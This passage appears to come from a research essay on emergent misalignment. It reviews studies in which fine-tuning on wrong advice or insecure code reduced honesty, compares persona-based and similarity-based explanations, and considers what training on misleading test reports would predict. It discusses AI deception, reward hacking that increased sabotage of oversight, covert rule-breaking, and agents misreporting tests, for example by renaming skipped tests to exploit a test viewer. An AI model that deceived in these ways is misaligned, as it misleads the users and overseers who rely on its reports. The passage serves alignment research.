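The test has only about 180 questions, so most of these individual differences could be due to chance. But training on wrong answers led to more deception than training on correct ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The effects on one part of MASK were much larger. Llama's honesty score on that part was 49.3 after training on correct financial advice and 21.2 after training on subtly wrong financial advice. On another part of MASK, scores were sometimes higher after training on wrong advice. Qwen scored 85.6 after correct medical advice and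 97.6 after subtly wrong medical advice.

Hu and colleagues' most striking claim is that honesty falls by more than 20% when as little as 1% of otherwise ordinary training data is misaligned. That is a relative fall, for Qwen, on one part of MASK. Llama's detailed results are less dramatic. With 1% of wrong medical advice it scored 50.4, slightly more than the 47.8 it had scored before any training, though well below the 62.8 it reached on the ordinary data alone. (The text describes Llama's result as a decline of 8%.)

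### What the examples suggest about the assistant

These results may differ because the training examples fit different kinds of assistant. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects a helpful one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that secretly insecure code fits a malicious character better than a competent assistant, so training on it makes the malicious character more likely everywhere. A wrong guess about a blogger's gender fits a competent assistant who made a mistake, so training on such guesses needn't change the model's other behavior.

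A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this. They kept the insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and the broad misalignment didn't appear on the standard questions. Tan and colleagues found that models trained this way still write insecure code about as often as those trained with the original messages, so they had learned the same skill without becoming generally malicious. Some misalignment can remain, however. Dubiński and colleagues later found that 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar educational explanation.

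Evidence also comes from models' internal features. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in models trained on bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that such training also amplifies features related to deception and manipulation in four open models.

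The character account doesn't explain everything. Wrong mathematics looks more like incompetence than malice, yet training on it lowered Llama's honesty on one part of MASK from 56.9 to 34.3. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some models that give harmful answers still identify themselves as aligned, which is odd if they have adopted a consistently evil character.

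Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, prefer a simpler explanation, that bad behaviour spreads to prompts the original model already represents in a similar way to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less evil the further the prompt was from the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. That figure overstates the support for the theory a little, because it uses averages over groups of prompts and the best-performing layer of each model. Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, and emergent misalignment fell by about half on average. If only the assistant's character mattered, the format shouldn't make that much difference. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds similar sensitivity to the length of the training answers.

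The amount of data differs too. Hu and colleagues used roughly 5,000 to 10,000 examples per subject, while the gender experiment used at most 284 from its main set of posts. Training a model on 5,000 wrong guesses about bloggers, or on 34 pieces of insecure code, would help show whether the kind of example or the number of examples matters more.

Subtle examples don't appear to be any safer than obvious ones. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. However, their grading excluded absurd answers, which were more common from models trained on obviously wrong advice. They also found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight without making the model broadly malicious, so deceptive habits can evidently spread to some extent without a full change of character.

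### What this predicts for near misses

All the training that produced emergent misalignment rewarded the bad behaviour. SFT on near misses with warnings also rewards at least the words of the misleading report, so it could in principle weaken honesty on tasks unrelated to test reports. Asking for the bad behaviour in the prompt may prevent much of that, as it did with the insecure code.

Training on preference pairs that mark a misleading report as the worse answer can also change a model's preferences on other subjects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on pairs of medical answers with the harmful one marked as better. They came to prefer harmful answers to general questions as well. Reward models trained on pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one marked as better, did not. If correct labels generalize as widely as reversed ones,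 pairs of test reports could teach a grader to prefer honesty in a fairly wide range of cases. But harmful medical advice differs from sound advice far more plainly than "every test that ran passed" differs from a complete report, so the result may not carry over to subtle deception.

Avoidance has so far spread most widely when the training stated the rule. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that studied covert actions in o3 and o4-mini with OpenAI, says the training covered only a narrow set of environments in which a model could secretly break rules, but reduced covert behaviour across 26 tests that went beyond those environments. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that the rate for o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, though rare, serious failures remained. Awareness of being tested may explain some of the improvement, but a developer could still reasonably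 use near misses to illustrate a written principle, such as "mention anything that would change the reader's conclusion", instead of hoping that the model works the principle out from the pairs.

The agent would probably learn from the pairs alone to mention skipped tests, and perhaps a search that returned nothing, since the two reports look alike. It might still summarise an investment without mentioning the fees. Testing it on new reports about skipped tests wouldn't reveal this. To find out, the developer would have to keep whole kinds of omission out of the training data and test the agent on those.

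None of these studies measured whether a model's lies became more convincing in a new area, so it is harder to say how far deceptive technique would spread. The tendency to deceive can stay confined to the topics used in training. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) reports that models trained to mislead on chosen topics seldom did so on others. Technique may well spread even less. Renaming skipped tests to exploit a flaw in one company's test viewer is useless in a conversation about a loan, and a capable model already knows general tricks such as leaving out the exception. If training on near misses made an agent deceptive outside coding, it would more likely be because the agent had become more willing to use tricks it already knew.
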